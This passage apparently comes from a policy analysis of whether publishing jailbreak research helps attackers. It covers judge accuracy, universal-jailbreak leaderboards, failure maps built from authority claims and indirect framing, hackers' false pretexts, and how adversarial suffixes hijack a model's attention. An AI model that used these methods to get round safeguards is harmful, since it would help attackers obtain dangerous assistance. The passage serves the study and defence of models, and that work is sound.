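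Wan and colleagues then had eight automatic judges assess the same 1,040 answers from two small Llama models under an attack that adds optimized text to a request. One of the researchers labeled every answer by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. For a single model, the measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

Judges can also get the total nearly right while misjudging many individual answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 answers, close to the correct total of 48, but only 13 of them were among the 48. At least 32 of the other 45 were refusals, which the tool flagged because of their subject, mostly requests about making bombs or other weapons.

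These errors can reverse a comparison between models. By hand count, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3, a difference well within chance. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench test suite gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, while the moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The success rate also depends on the cutoff, even with one judge. On a five-point scale of harm, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

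The hand labels came from a single person and are also disputable. Still, it makes little sense to compare the 63.2% rate from Kang and colleagues with a rate from another paper and conclude that one attack is better. Large differences within a single study are safer to rely on. For example, a white-box attack that disables refusals inside the model scored at least 58 points higher than the optimized text under all eight judges.

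An inaccurate judge also makes an attacker's private map inaccurate, because the search program learns from the judge's scores. If the moderation tool had guided a search on these answers, more than three quarters of the successes it flagged would have been false. A published map with careful human labels could save an attacker some trouble, although an attacker who wants working instructions for a crime can usually tell a refusal from an answer without it.

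### What experience adds to guesswork

The best available test of how much a rough map helps an attacker is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California. The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing techniques that tend to work. The red-teamer's experience amounts to an unwritten sensitivity map of AI models in general.

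They tested both sets on the leading models of four companies, using requests in five domains of harm: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
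|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Raw counts understate the advantage of experience because the expert set was half the size. Experience raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok (about 12 times) and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini (about 26 times). The expected number of attempts to find one that works fell from 16 to 1.3 on Grok and from 56 to 2.2 on Gemini.

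The red-teamer's gain came from leaving out techniques that did nothing or made an attack worse, not from finding new kinds of weakness. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the expert and random success rates rose and fell almost together (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues measured each technique's effect by taking the success rate of random combinations that included it and subtracting the rate of those that didn't, which gives a simple sensitivity map. Their published chart uses labels such as "Primitive 9", so readers can see how much the techniques differ without learning which is which.

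Anybody willing to run a thousand random combinations could make the same map. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, some of the successful attacks used building blocks that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI mostly rewrote them before use because it assumed developers had patched the exact prompts in circulation. An explanation of why a technique works may therefore stay useful for longer than a working prompt.

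The true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. In a check against human labels, the automatic judges missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold.

A new version of a model can make part of an old map useless. Ten jailbreaks in the expert set were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none of them were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3.

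The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply only to attacks written in advance. Timm and colleagues left out programs that adapt to the target's responses, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced an automated adaptive technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

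### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI also measures how long its own experts take to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours, about forty times as long, on the later one.

The expert found and used a publicly known weakness to attack the earlier system, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. This is the clearest case of public knowledge saving an attacker most of the work, though it doesn't show how long the earlier system would have taken to break if nobody had published the weakness. The comparison also involves only two systems, and other safeguards had improved in the meantime.

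Safeguards also vary widely within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed to break a model's safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also said open-weight models were about fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. AISI explains that some defenses, such as a second model that monitors conversations, may cover only one kind of harm. A map of a model's weaknesses could therefore save an attacker hours in biology but perhaps only ten minutes in a neglected area.

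Greater intelligence has not made models noticeably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the hard science test, with their resistance in a public attack competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company's effort on defenses seems to matter much more. Even so, AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though it said a novice would need far longer than its experts to find one.

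The measurements are in hours of skilled work, so they complement FAR.AI's dollar figures. A program can repeat a cheap attempt thousands of times, but an attacker can't simply buy seven hours of an AISI expert's time. A published map that replaced those hours would therefore be worth more than the expert's wages for them.

### What developers find before release

Outsiders are competing with the developer's own search, which can be very large. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A single A100, a common AI chip, would have needed about 80 years. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that others reported.

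The company reused this private map for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds became regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

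That improvement shows how quickly a map of GPT-5.6 Sol could go out of date. It is weaker evidence about attacks OpenAI has never seen, since a company tests against the kinds of jailbreak it knows. An outside map is most useful to the company, and most dangerous in an attacker's hands, when it covers something the internal search missed.

### What real attackers have used

Developers that publish threat reports can describe only the attackers they notice. With that limit, the published cases contain few signs of sophisticated search.

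In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, an analysis of how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used Gemini. The group saw a handful of attempts in which attackers copied jailbreak prompts from public sources and added their own request at the end. Others rephrased a refused request or just sent it again. According to Google, none of these attempts got past the safeguards.

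Attackers had more success with false excuses. In November 2025 the same group reported that Gemini had refused a request from hackers linked to China, but gave them useful answers when they presented it as part of a hacking contest. Hackers linked to Iran posed as students. That month Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. The hackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company, and divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

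According to the companies, the hackers in these cases didn't use optimized text, gradients or other methods that someone would need a research paper to learn. The closest they came to using publications was copying public prompts, which failed. But a false excuse exploits a sensitivity, as a phisher's blurred logo does, and with a published map the hackers would have known which claims to try first.

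Some attackers pass such knowledge on in person. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, mentions cells of the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram that trained one another in jailbreaking. This account is second-hand, but if accurate, the group had its own rough map and a way to distribute it, without help from researchers.

### Where a public map would save effort

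A map of a weak model saves too little money to change many attackers' plans. If experience reduced the cost of a universal jailbreak by the same proportion as the number of attempts, the cost would fall from $58 to about $5 on Grok 4.5 and from $278 to about $11 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those prices don't include the risk of a ban. If a company blocks an account after 20 different combinations, a random searcher on Gemini has about a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak before the ban, while a searcher with the red-teamer's experience is almost certain to find one. On Grok, the random searcher's chance is already 73%. Besides saving a few hundred dollars, the map could therefore make a real difference to an attacker who fears exposure, provided that the company watches for failed attempts and has not yet fixed the weaknesses the map shows.

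A published map would save an attacker hardly any work on an open-weight model. According to AISI, basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals altogether. An attacker who can do that doesn't need to know which wording gets past them. The map might still help an attacker find jailbreaks that transfer to a monitored system.

The value of general experience is hardest to judge for the strongest models. Making a search that costs at least $14,000 twelve times more efficient would save at least $12,800, but the experiment provides no evidence that experience does this for those models. If one random combination in 1,000 had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol and experience had multiplied the odds by twelve, the expert set should have contained about six universal jailbreaks, but it contained none. Either such combinations are much rarer than one in 1,000, or knowledge gained on other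 models doesn't help with this one.

A map made on the strong model itself could be far more useful to an attacker, especially if it came from an adaptive search or many hours of expert work. Publishing it before a fix could cut the next attacker's work from seven hours to about ten minutes. Anyone who can search the internet and pay for a few hundred prompts can already learn, in general, which kinds of technique work.

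## The 2026 "Manifold of Failure" maps

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published example of a behavioral sensitivity map for jailbreaks. The security researchers who wrote it, several of them at Amazon and Cisco, worked independently of their employers. They sent about 15,000 prompts to each of three language models and recorded where on a two-dimensional grid each model failed. The models were Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024; GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight OpenAI model from the 3 + 2 experiment; and GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model that runs only on the company's servers. All three are well behind today's strongest models.

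### How the search fills the grid

The horizontal axis measures how indirect a request is, from 0 for a plain request to 1 for one made through a metaphor or a hypothetical story. The vertical axis measures how much authority the user claims, from 0 for none to 1 for a claim to be an administrator or expert. Each axis has 25 steps, so the grid has 625 cells. A language model scores each prompt on both axes.

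Experiments with harmless questions provide good evidence that claims of authority change what models do. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers 56 model versions that had to choose between a right and a wrong answer. When the prompt included an expert's argument for the wrong answer, the models switched to it in 55% of trials. They switched in 21% of trials when the prompt included a majority opinion, and in less than 1% when it included social framing that favored no particular answer. However, the kind of authority that leads models to answer factual questions wrongly may not lead them to help with a crime.

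To fill the grid, Munshi and colleagues used MAP-Elites, the standard algorithm for quality-diversity search and the basis of Rainbow Teaming. Starting from 100 varied prompts, the program repeats the same steps 15,000 times. It picks a saved prompt and alters it, usually by shifting it along one of the axes, but sometimes by paraphrasing it or combining it with another. The target model answers the new prompt, and two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score the answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and violence. The prompt's score is the highest of the ten:

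Q(p) = max over categories c of JudgeScore_c(p)

The higher-scoring prompt keeps the cell, which counts as failing when that score is above 0.5.

A search can also keep its prompts varied without a grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the similarity of their text, so nobody has to choose axes in advance. Munshi and colleagues chose the axes for their map, so a weakness that depends on something else, such as the language of the request, could be present all over the map without showing up as a pattern.

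### Three very different maps

| Model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The 93.9% for Llama-3-8B is the share of cells in which at least one prompt succeeded, not the share of prompts that succeeded. The search sent about 38 prompts per filled cell on Llama-3-8B. If it had spread them evenly, and each had succeeded independently with a probability of only 7%, then 1 − 0.93³⁸, or about 94%, of the cells would have failed. On GPT-OSS-20B, with about 67 prompts per filled cell, a success rate of roughly 1.5% would produce the 64.3% under the same assumptions. The true rates may be much higher, but a map of the best result in each cell doesn't show whether a model complies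 almost always or only occasionally.

Keeping the best result also preserves the judges' mistakes. Judges that wrongly flagged a random 1.5% of harmless answers could have produced the whole GPT-OSS-20B map without a single real jailbreak. This is unlikely, because the same judges scored about 15,000 GPT-5-Mini answers and gave none of them more than 0.5. They might still misjudge the other two models' answers more often. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could be biased and that people should check the labels.

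GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50 looks like a product of the scoring. The judges give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" and a degree of confidence. If the final score is the average of the two, an answer they consider safe can't score above 0.5, even when they are fully confident. A gradient-based attack on GPT-OSS-20B also peaked at exactly 0.5 without producing a failing cell, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, GPT-5-Mini's mean of 0.47 may reflect confident verdicts of "safe" rather than moderately harmful answers, and the ceiling means only that the judges never voted "unsafe".

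The number of failing cells also depends on the threshold. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, lowered the threshold to 0.30 in a small later run on GPT-5-Mini, where seven of the 14 filled cells counted as failing.

Even at the original threshold, the absence of failing cells doesn't prove that GPT-5-Mini is safe across the grid. The search never reached 173 cells, and in the others it may have missed a prompt that makes the model fail. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, proved that the fraction of cells a search has covered puts no limit on how bad the worst uncovered cell can be. They studied models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution, but the proof applies to any such grid. They also built an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. Raising coverage from 55%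 to 82% did not change the severity of the worst uncovered cell, and at 96% coverage it was still 62% of the original maximum.

Munshi and colleagues conclude from their maps that failures form connected regions, which they call "behavioral attraction basins", rather than isolated points. This would make a map more useful to both attackers and defenders, since one known failure would point to others nearby. On Llama-3-8B nearly every filled cell fails, so failing cells would almost inevitably be next to each other. GPT-OSS-20B is a better test because its failing and safe cells are mixed together, and a small change in a prompt can move it from one to the other. Some failures cluster there, but one cell is a much less reliable guide to its neighbors than on Llama-3-8B.

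All three maps also have narrow horizontal bands in which the score changes abruptly with the amount of authority claimed. Munshi and colleagues interpret these as thresholds at which a model recognizes authority. The bands may instead appear because the language model that places prompts on the axes tends to assign round numbers. Some rows of the grid would then receive few prompts, which alone would lower their best scores.

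### Coverage compared with other searches

Munshi and colleagues also tested several other methods, including the prompt-rewriting programs PAIR and TAP, with the same budget of 15,000 queries and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. Each pair of numbers below gives the number of filled cells, then the number of failing cells.

| Search | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
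| Random prompts | 33 / 30 | 5 / 3 | 31 / 0 |
| TAP | 261 / 255 | 160 / 68 | 188 / 0 |
| PAIR | 384 / 291 | 395 / 73 | 366 / 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 / 370 | 227 / 146 | 452 / 0 |

On Llama-3-8B, random prompts covered 5.28% of the grid and MAP-Elites covered 63.04%. Much of that difference arises because MAP-Elites uses half its alterations to move prompts along the two axes, while the random prompts mostly landed in the same few cells. PAIR covered 61.44% even though it isn't designed to spread prompts across the grid.

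Coverage also depends on the prompts rather than the target's answers, because a cell counts as filled whatever the model does. The map for GPT-OSS-20B covers only 36.32% of the grid, but PAIR reached 63.20% of the same grid, so prompts exist for many more cells than the map shows. The gap is therefore a limit of the search, although Munshi and colleagues suggest it could mean that large parts of the grid resist exploration.

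The number of failing cells is a better measure of what MAP-Elites adds. MAP-Elites found 27% more than PAIR on Llama-3-8B and twice as many on GPT-OSS-20B. This helps a developer who wants to see different kinds of failure much more than an attacker who needs one jailbreak, since every method reached the maximum score on Llama-3-8B and even random prompts reached 0.97 on GPT-OSS-20B.

Some of the comparison figures are doubtful. For the gradient-based attack on Llama-3-8B, the study reports 7.20% coverage, which is 45 filled cells, but also 173 failing cells. These figures can't both be right, because a failing cell is by definition filled.

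The results of a test of the scoring method are also suspiciously regular. When a single measure of toxicity replaces the ten harm categories, the mean score falls by 22% on all three models, and coverage falls by five or six cells on each. Three separate searches would normally vary more than that. The explanation given for these results is based on what a toxicity classifier would be expected to miss, so these rows may be estimates rather than measurements. These doubts don't undermine the basic contrast between the three maps, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between methods.

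### Whether a map carries over to another model

An attacker might map a cheap or unmonitored model and use the result on a better-protected one. A common way to compare two sets of failing cells is the Jaccard measure, the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two sets is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For the failing cells of Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-Mini it is 0, because GPT-5-Mini has no failing cells. An attacker who used the Llama-3-8B map against GPT-5-Mini would have 370 cells to try, none of them known to fail on GPT-5-Mini. GPT-OSS-20B has 146 failing cells, so its index with Llama-3-8B is at most 146/370, or 0.39, which would require all 146 to fail on Llama-3-8B too.

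The same counts limit how much the Llama map could help someone attacking GPT-OSS-20B. In the best case for the attacker, all 146 cells that fail on GPT-OSS-20B are among the 370 on the Llama map. The share of cells that fail would then be:

146/370 ≈ 0.39 with the map, and 146/625 ≈ 0.23 without it

The map would therefore improve the hit rate by a factor of about 1.7 at most, because it rules out only 255 of the 625 cells. Even that estimate is generous, because the search on Llama-3-8B never reached 231 of those cells. It tested the other 24 and found no failures. Among the cells it reached, avoiding those 24 could improve the hit rate by less than 7%, which hardly justifies making a map.

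Bhatt and colleagues proved that some failures must transfer between two models that behave similarly enough. If the models' scores for the same prompt never differ by more than δ, every prompt that scores above 0.5 + δ on one also makes the other fail. But Llama-3-8B reached 1.00 and GPT-5-Mini never exceeded 0.50, so δ would have to be at least 0.5 for this pair. The guarantee would then cover no prompts, because it would require a score above the maximum of 1.

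A high Jaccard measure wouldn't by itself establish transfer either. Two searches that alter prompts in the same way tend to reach the same parts of the grid. If they visited the same cells, and each model failed on an independent random 80% of them, the measure would be 0.8² / (2 × 0.8 − 0.8²), or about 0.67.

A better experiment would take new prompts from cells that fail on the first model and from cells that don't, send both groups to the second model and compare the success rates. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) doesn't include this experiment, but its maps give a little more evidence. They cover four models, all now superseded, on a grid of 216 cells defined by attack type, the way the text is disguised and its length. The models had clearly different weaknesses. One kind of disguise appeared in the top result for three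 of the four, while attacks based on personas or authority seemed more model-specific. Mitra presents this as an observation about the best prompts, not a test of transfer. The requests were also generic placeholders, and the judge mainly checked for refusal phrases, so a "success" didn't require a harmful answer.

On the available evidence, an attacker can't count on a map made for one model to work on another. Closely related models may be an exception, as they were when Hergert and colleagues compared errors on a harmless task.

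### The claim that failing regions persist

A developer can respond to a map by adding a program that rewrites dangerous prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* gives a computer-checked proof that no such program can be complete if it meets two reasonable conditions. It must be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and it must leave safe prompts unchanged. How much the proof rules out depends on what "complete" means.

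The argument treats prompts as points in a connected space, where one can move gradually from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. Along the way, the harm score rises to the threshold, here 0.5. The defense rewrites prompts but leaves those below the threshold unchanged. Because it is continuous, it can't suddenly start changing prompts at the threshold, so at least one prompt with a score of exactly 0.5 also gets through unchanged.

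This result is much weaker than the survival of a whole failing region. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1 and each prompt's harm score equals its number. A defense could replace every number above 0.5 with 0.5 and leave the rest alone. This defense is continuous and doesn't change safe prompts, and no prompt scores above 0.5 afterwards. The border prompt at 0.5 still gets through, as the theorem requires, but it isn't a failure by the definition used for the maps.

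For a failing region to survive, the score must rise faster at the border than the defense can bring it down. Let G be the slope of the score there. Let K be the most that the defense can stretch the distance between two prompts, and let ℓ be the most that it can change the score per unit of distance that it moves a prompt. At distance d from the border point, the defense can move a prompt by at most (K + 1)d, which lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. Some failing prompts must therefore survive if:

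G > ℓ(K + 1)

For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that G is about 5 and ℓ about 1, and set K at 1. The condition holds, since 5 > 2. But the guarantee covers only prompts whose original score is above 0.5 + 2d. Scores can't exceed 1, so those prompts all lie within 0.25 of the border point. The map's sides have length 1, so a circle of that radius covers less than a fifth of it, and part of the circle is safe to begin with.

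But the estimate of ℓ is hard to justify. It is for a hypothetical defense that moves each failing prompt to the nearest safe one. Near the steep border, the shortest path to a safe prompt runs straight down the slope, where the score changes by about 5 per unit of distance. So ℓ is at least about 5, and the condition becomes 5 > 10, which is false. No other value of K satisfies the condition, because K can't be negative. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for the defense that Bhatt and colleagues describe.

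Their own simulations lead to the same conclusion. They made a new map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with 82 filled cells, 66 of them failing. They then simulated defenses that moved each failing prompt up to a set number of steps across the grid, and looked up the score of the cell where it landed. With a limit of one step, 55 cells still failed, compared with 29 at three steps, 3 at five, and none at eight. In every case ℓ was as large as the steepest slope on the map, so the theorem did not predict that any region would survive.

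The condition did hold for a different imaginary defense, which moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction that lowers the score fastest. The theorem correctly predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, but 65 others did too, as expected for a defense that barely lowers the score. None of these simulations rewrote an actual prompt.

Bhatt and colleagues make clear that many real defenses also fall outside the theorem. A filter that blocks suspicious prompts isn't continuous, because it can block one prompt and allow a nearly identical one. The theorem doesn't cover safety training, human review or filters that check the model's answer either. The strongest models rely on these methods much more than on rewriting prompts.

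Because the bound establishes so little, a developer has to measure how many failures remain after a repair. This means looking for new failures as well as retesting the old ones, because the repair may have caused some.

Shihab and Afrin therefore searched again from the beginning after repairing a grading model. They had trained it on the exploits from the first search, which were wrong solutions that it scored higher than the correct originals. The exploit rate fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. In a separate repetition, the number of exploits fell from 44 to one. The improvement came from training on exploits, not from the variety that the grid had preserved, so at least in that case, a list of failures would have been as useful for repair as a map.

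### Publishing the maps and the framework

Munshi and colleagues released their mapping framework, the scoring metrics and a dataset for each model. They want such maps to become a standard part of safety evaluation, so that developers can repair specific weaknesses, compare models and test new versions. They also note that the authority thresholds matter for designing attacks as well as defenses. But the maps of these models add little to what an attacker could easily find out.

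On Llama-3-8B, an attacker who picks a filled cell at random already has a 94% chance of choosing one where the model fails, and a map can raise that only to 100%. On GPT-OSS-20B, the same attacker without a map must try about 1.6 cells on average to find a failure, or about 4.3 if every unvisited cell is safe. Both are open-weight models, so nobody can block the attacker for trying more. It was also public knowledge long before the maps that indirect requests and claims of authority can work, and the hackers who posed as students or contest players evidently thought of this without a grid.

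Working prompts would save an attacker more effort than a map does. A failing cell means only that some prompt there succeeded, so an attacker with only the map still has to find that prompt or a similar one. But the released framework automates that search. To map GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues evaluated 400 prompts in about 130 minutes for about $15. This produced 66 failing cells, each with a prompt that the judge rated as successful, for about 23 cents per cell. At the same price per prompt, a full run of 15,000 prompts would cost under $600.

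These prices apply to an old and poorly defended model. They also leave out the risk of being caught, which matters more on a monitored service. The 400 prompts yielded one failing cell per six attempts, so a company that blocked accounts after a few suspicious prompts could make such a search inconvenient, even against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Someone who already had the prompts could instead start with one known to work.

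The framework is probably more useful to an attacker than the maps are, since it can produce prompts for models that Munshi and colleagues never tested. But its added value is limited because attackers already had alternatives such as PAIR, which has been public since 2023 and found 291 failing cells on Llama-3-8B with the same number of queries.

The argument for publishing a map, even one without prompts, is much weaker for a strong model with few failures. If only five of the 625 cells fail, an attacker who tries cells in random order would need to search about 104 on average to find one that fails. At 38 prompts per cell, that is about 4,000 prompts, compared with about 38 for someone who has the map. Even without prompts, the map would save the attacker 99% of the search. A reassurance based on Llama-3-8B therefore shouldn't be applied to a map of a well-defended model, particularly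 if its developer hasn't yet fixed the failing cells.

Mitra also released code, with records of the type of attack, the disguise and the score behind each map. The requests were placeholders, so the files contain no working request for anything specifically harmful, but other researchers can use them to check which result belongs to which cell. With only a map, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a failing cell contained dangerous instructions or a harmless answer that the judges misread, and developers couldn't test a new version of a model against the same prompts.

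## The 2025 study of how adversarial suffixes work

The maps of Munshi and colleagues show where a model fails, but not why. Knowing the internal cause of a jailbreak might let developers repair many failures at once, or let attackers produce many at once. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (June 2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif traced how a well-known kind of jailbreak works inside a small language model, then used the finding to strengthen the attack and to defend against it.

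### Gibberish that gets past a refusal

An adversarial suffix is a string of words and symbols that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to get the model to answer it. Most suffixes look like gibberish because a program writes them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The program repeatedly swaps pieces of the suffix to make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing, because a model that starts this way tends to continue. Gradients show which swaps are worth trying, much as adversarial saliency maps showed which pixels to change.

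Earlier programs of this kind had done badly against chatbots with safety training. Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on Llama-2-7B using 25 harmful requests. It worked on 84% of 100 new requests, while the best earlier method worked on 35%. On Vicuna-7B, a less protected model, both methods worked on 98%.

The suffixes also worked on models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers optimized the suffixes on small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then used 388 harmful requests to test them on commercial models.

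| Model | Success with the request alone | Success with at least one suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries at each request, which raises the success rate. For PaLM-2, the researchers also counted a success if any of eight answers was harmful. Even so, the same suffixes worked on most requests to one company's model and almost none to another's. Zou and colleagues suggest that the difference arose partly because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. If so, the high figure for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of transfer between unrelated models.

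### What the 2023 team disclosed and published

Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI learned of the methods earlier in the same week. A few days is enough to block particular strings but hardly enough to retrain a model.

The team then released the method, the code and some of the suffixes. According to Metz, the team withheld other suffixes to prevent widespread misuse. Withholding them can't have prevented much misuse, because anyone with the code and a suitable computer could make new ones. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that a person could quickly create as many of these attacks as they wanted.

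Zou and colleagues said they published anyway because the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and any dedicated team would have found them. They considered the added harm small "for the time being" because people were already sharing many handmade jailbreaks, but they expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own. Their argument depends on what attackers could already do in July 2023 and on how little a jailbroken chatbot could accomplish then, and both have changed since.

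Zou and colleagues expected their published examples to stop working. On the day of release, the programmer Willison reported in a short blog post, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, that one of the strings still worked on ChatGPT. OpenAI had evidently not blocked that string before it was published, though one person's test doesn't show how long the flaw lasted. On the project's website, the researchers wrote that it was unclear whether developers could ever fully patch the underlying behavior.

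*Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary by Zou, Wang and colleagues on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan, describes what followed as a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaking and defense. The study by Ben-Tov and colleagues was part of that research.

### How a suffix crowds out the request

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and represents each one by a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from the tokens before it. For token i, the model gives each available token j a weight aᵢⱼ and adds up what they offer:

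outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies. The weights add up to 1, so when one part of the prompt gets more weight, the rest gets less. A real model does this many times in parallel in every layer, each time with different weights.

A chatbot's software wraps the user's text in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark where the model's answer should begin. The model predicts the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens. The information that has reached these tokens by then largely determines whether the answer opens with agreement or a refusal.

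As a simplified example, suppose the last template token gives a weight of 0.6 to a harmful request and 0.4 to everything else. If the attacker adds a suffix that receives a weight of 0.9, only 0.1 is left for the request and everything else combined. The request then has much less influence on how the answer begins, but it is still in the prompt, so the model can use it when writing the rest.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in real models. GCG suffixes supplied an abnormally large share of the information reaching the final template tokens, an effect they call hijacking.

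### Nearly 900,000 combinations

Some suffixes work on many harmful requests and others on only a few, although the same program generates them all. To find out why, the researchers made 1,200 suffixes using Gemma2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters. They paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, 889,200 pairs in all, and checked their findings on two other small open-weight models.

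Universality here means a suffix's success rate across all 741 requests. With that many requests, the margin of error is at most about four percentage points, which is small enough to separate strong suffixes from weak ones. The more universal suffixes were the stronger hijackers.

The evidence for that link is good, though weaker than 889,200 combinations might suggest. The study compares suffixes, so it has only 1,200 data points, all from one attack method. Scoring so many answers also requires an automatic judge, and the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared disagreed widely about suffix attacks. A judge that mistook 3% of refusals for successes would make a useless suffix look slightly universal, but it would hardly change the ranking of the strong ones.

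### Blocking and restoring one flow

A link between hijacking and universality doesn't prove that hijacking causes the jailbreak. Odd strings of symbols might attract the model's attention and weaken its refusal through a separate mechanism. In that case, hijacking would be a side effect, and preventing it would not stop the jailbreak.

The researchers tested this by changing the model's computation while it ran. They blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the final template tokens and left the prompt unchanged. If a jailbreak that had worked fails under this change, it depends on that flow. They also restored the flow in cases where the attack would otherwise fail. If the jailbreak then works, restoring the flow is enough to make it succeed.

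The blocking test alone could mislead, because cutting any large flow might disturb the model enough that it stops complying for unrelated reasons. The restoring test guards against this mistake, since such general damage would be very unlikely to make a failed jailbreak succeed. Together, the tests showed that the flow was critical to the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism "shallow" because it centers on the last few tokens before the answer.

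This is a much stronger basis for a repair than Moghadasi and Ghaderi had with GPT-2, where deleting the suspected cause of the failures made them slightly more common.

### A stronger attack and a defense

Ben-Tov and colleagues used the finding to make GCG suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. They also used it to weaken hijacking inside the model, which at least halved the attack's success and only slightly reduced the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks. They released their code and data.

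Comparing the factor of five with the factor of two favors the attack, because "up to five" is the attack's best result and "at least halved" is the defense's worst. The typical gain for the attack was less than fivefold, and the typical reduction from the defense was more than half.

The fivefold increase is also possible only for a weak attack, because no suffix can succeed on more than 100% of requests. A suffix that works on 12% of them could improve to 60%, but one that already works on 60% can't double. An attacker who makes many suffixes and keeps the best one would therefore gain much less than a factor of five. They would mainly save computing time, since fewer searches would end in a useless suffix.

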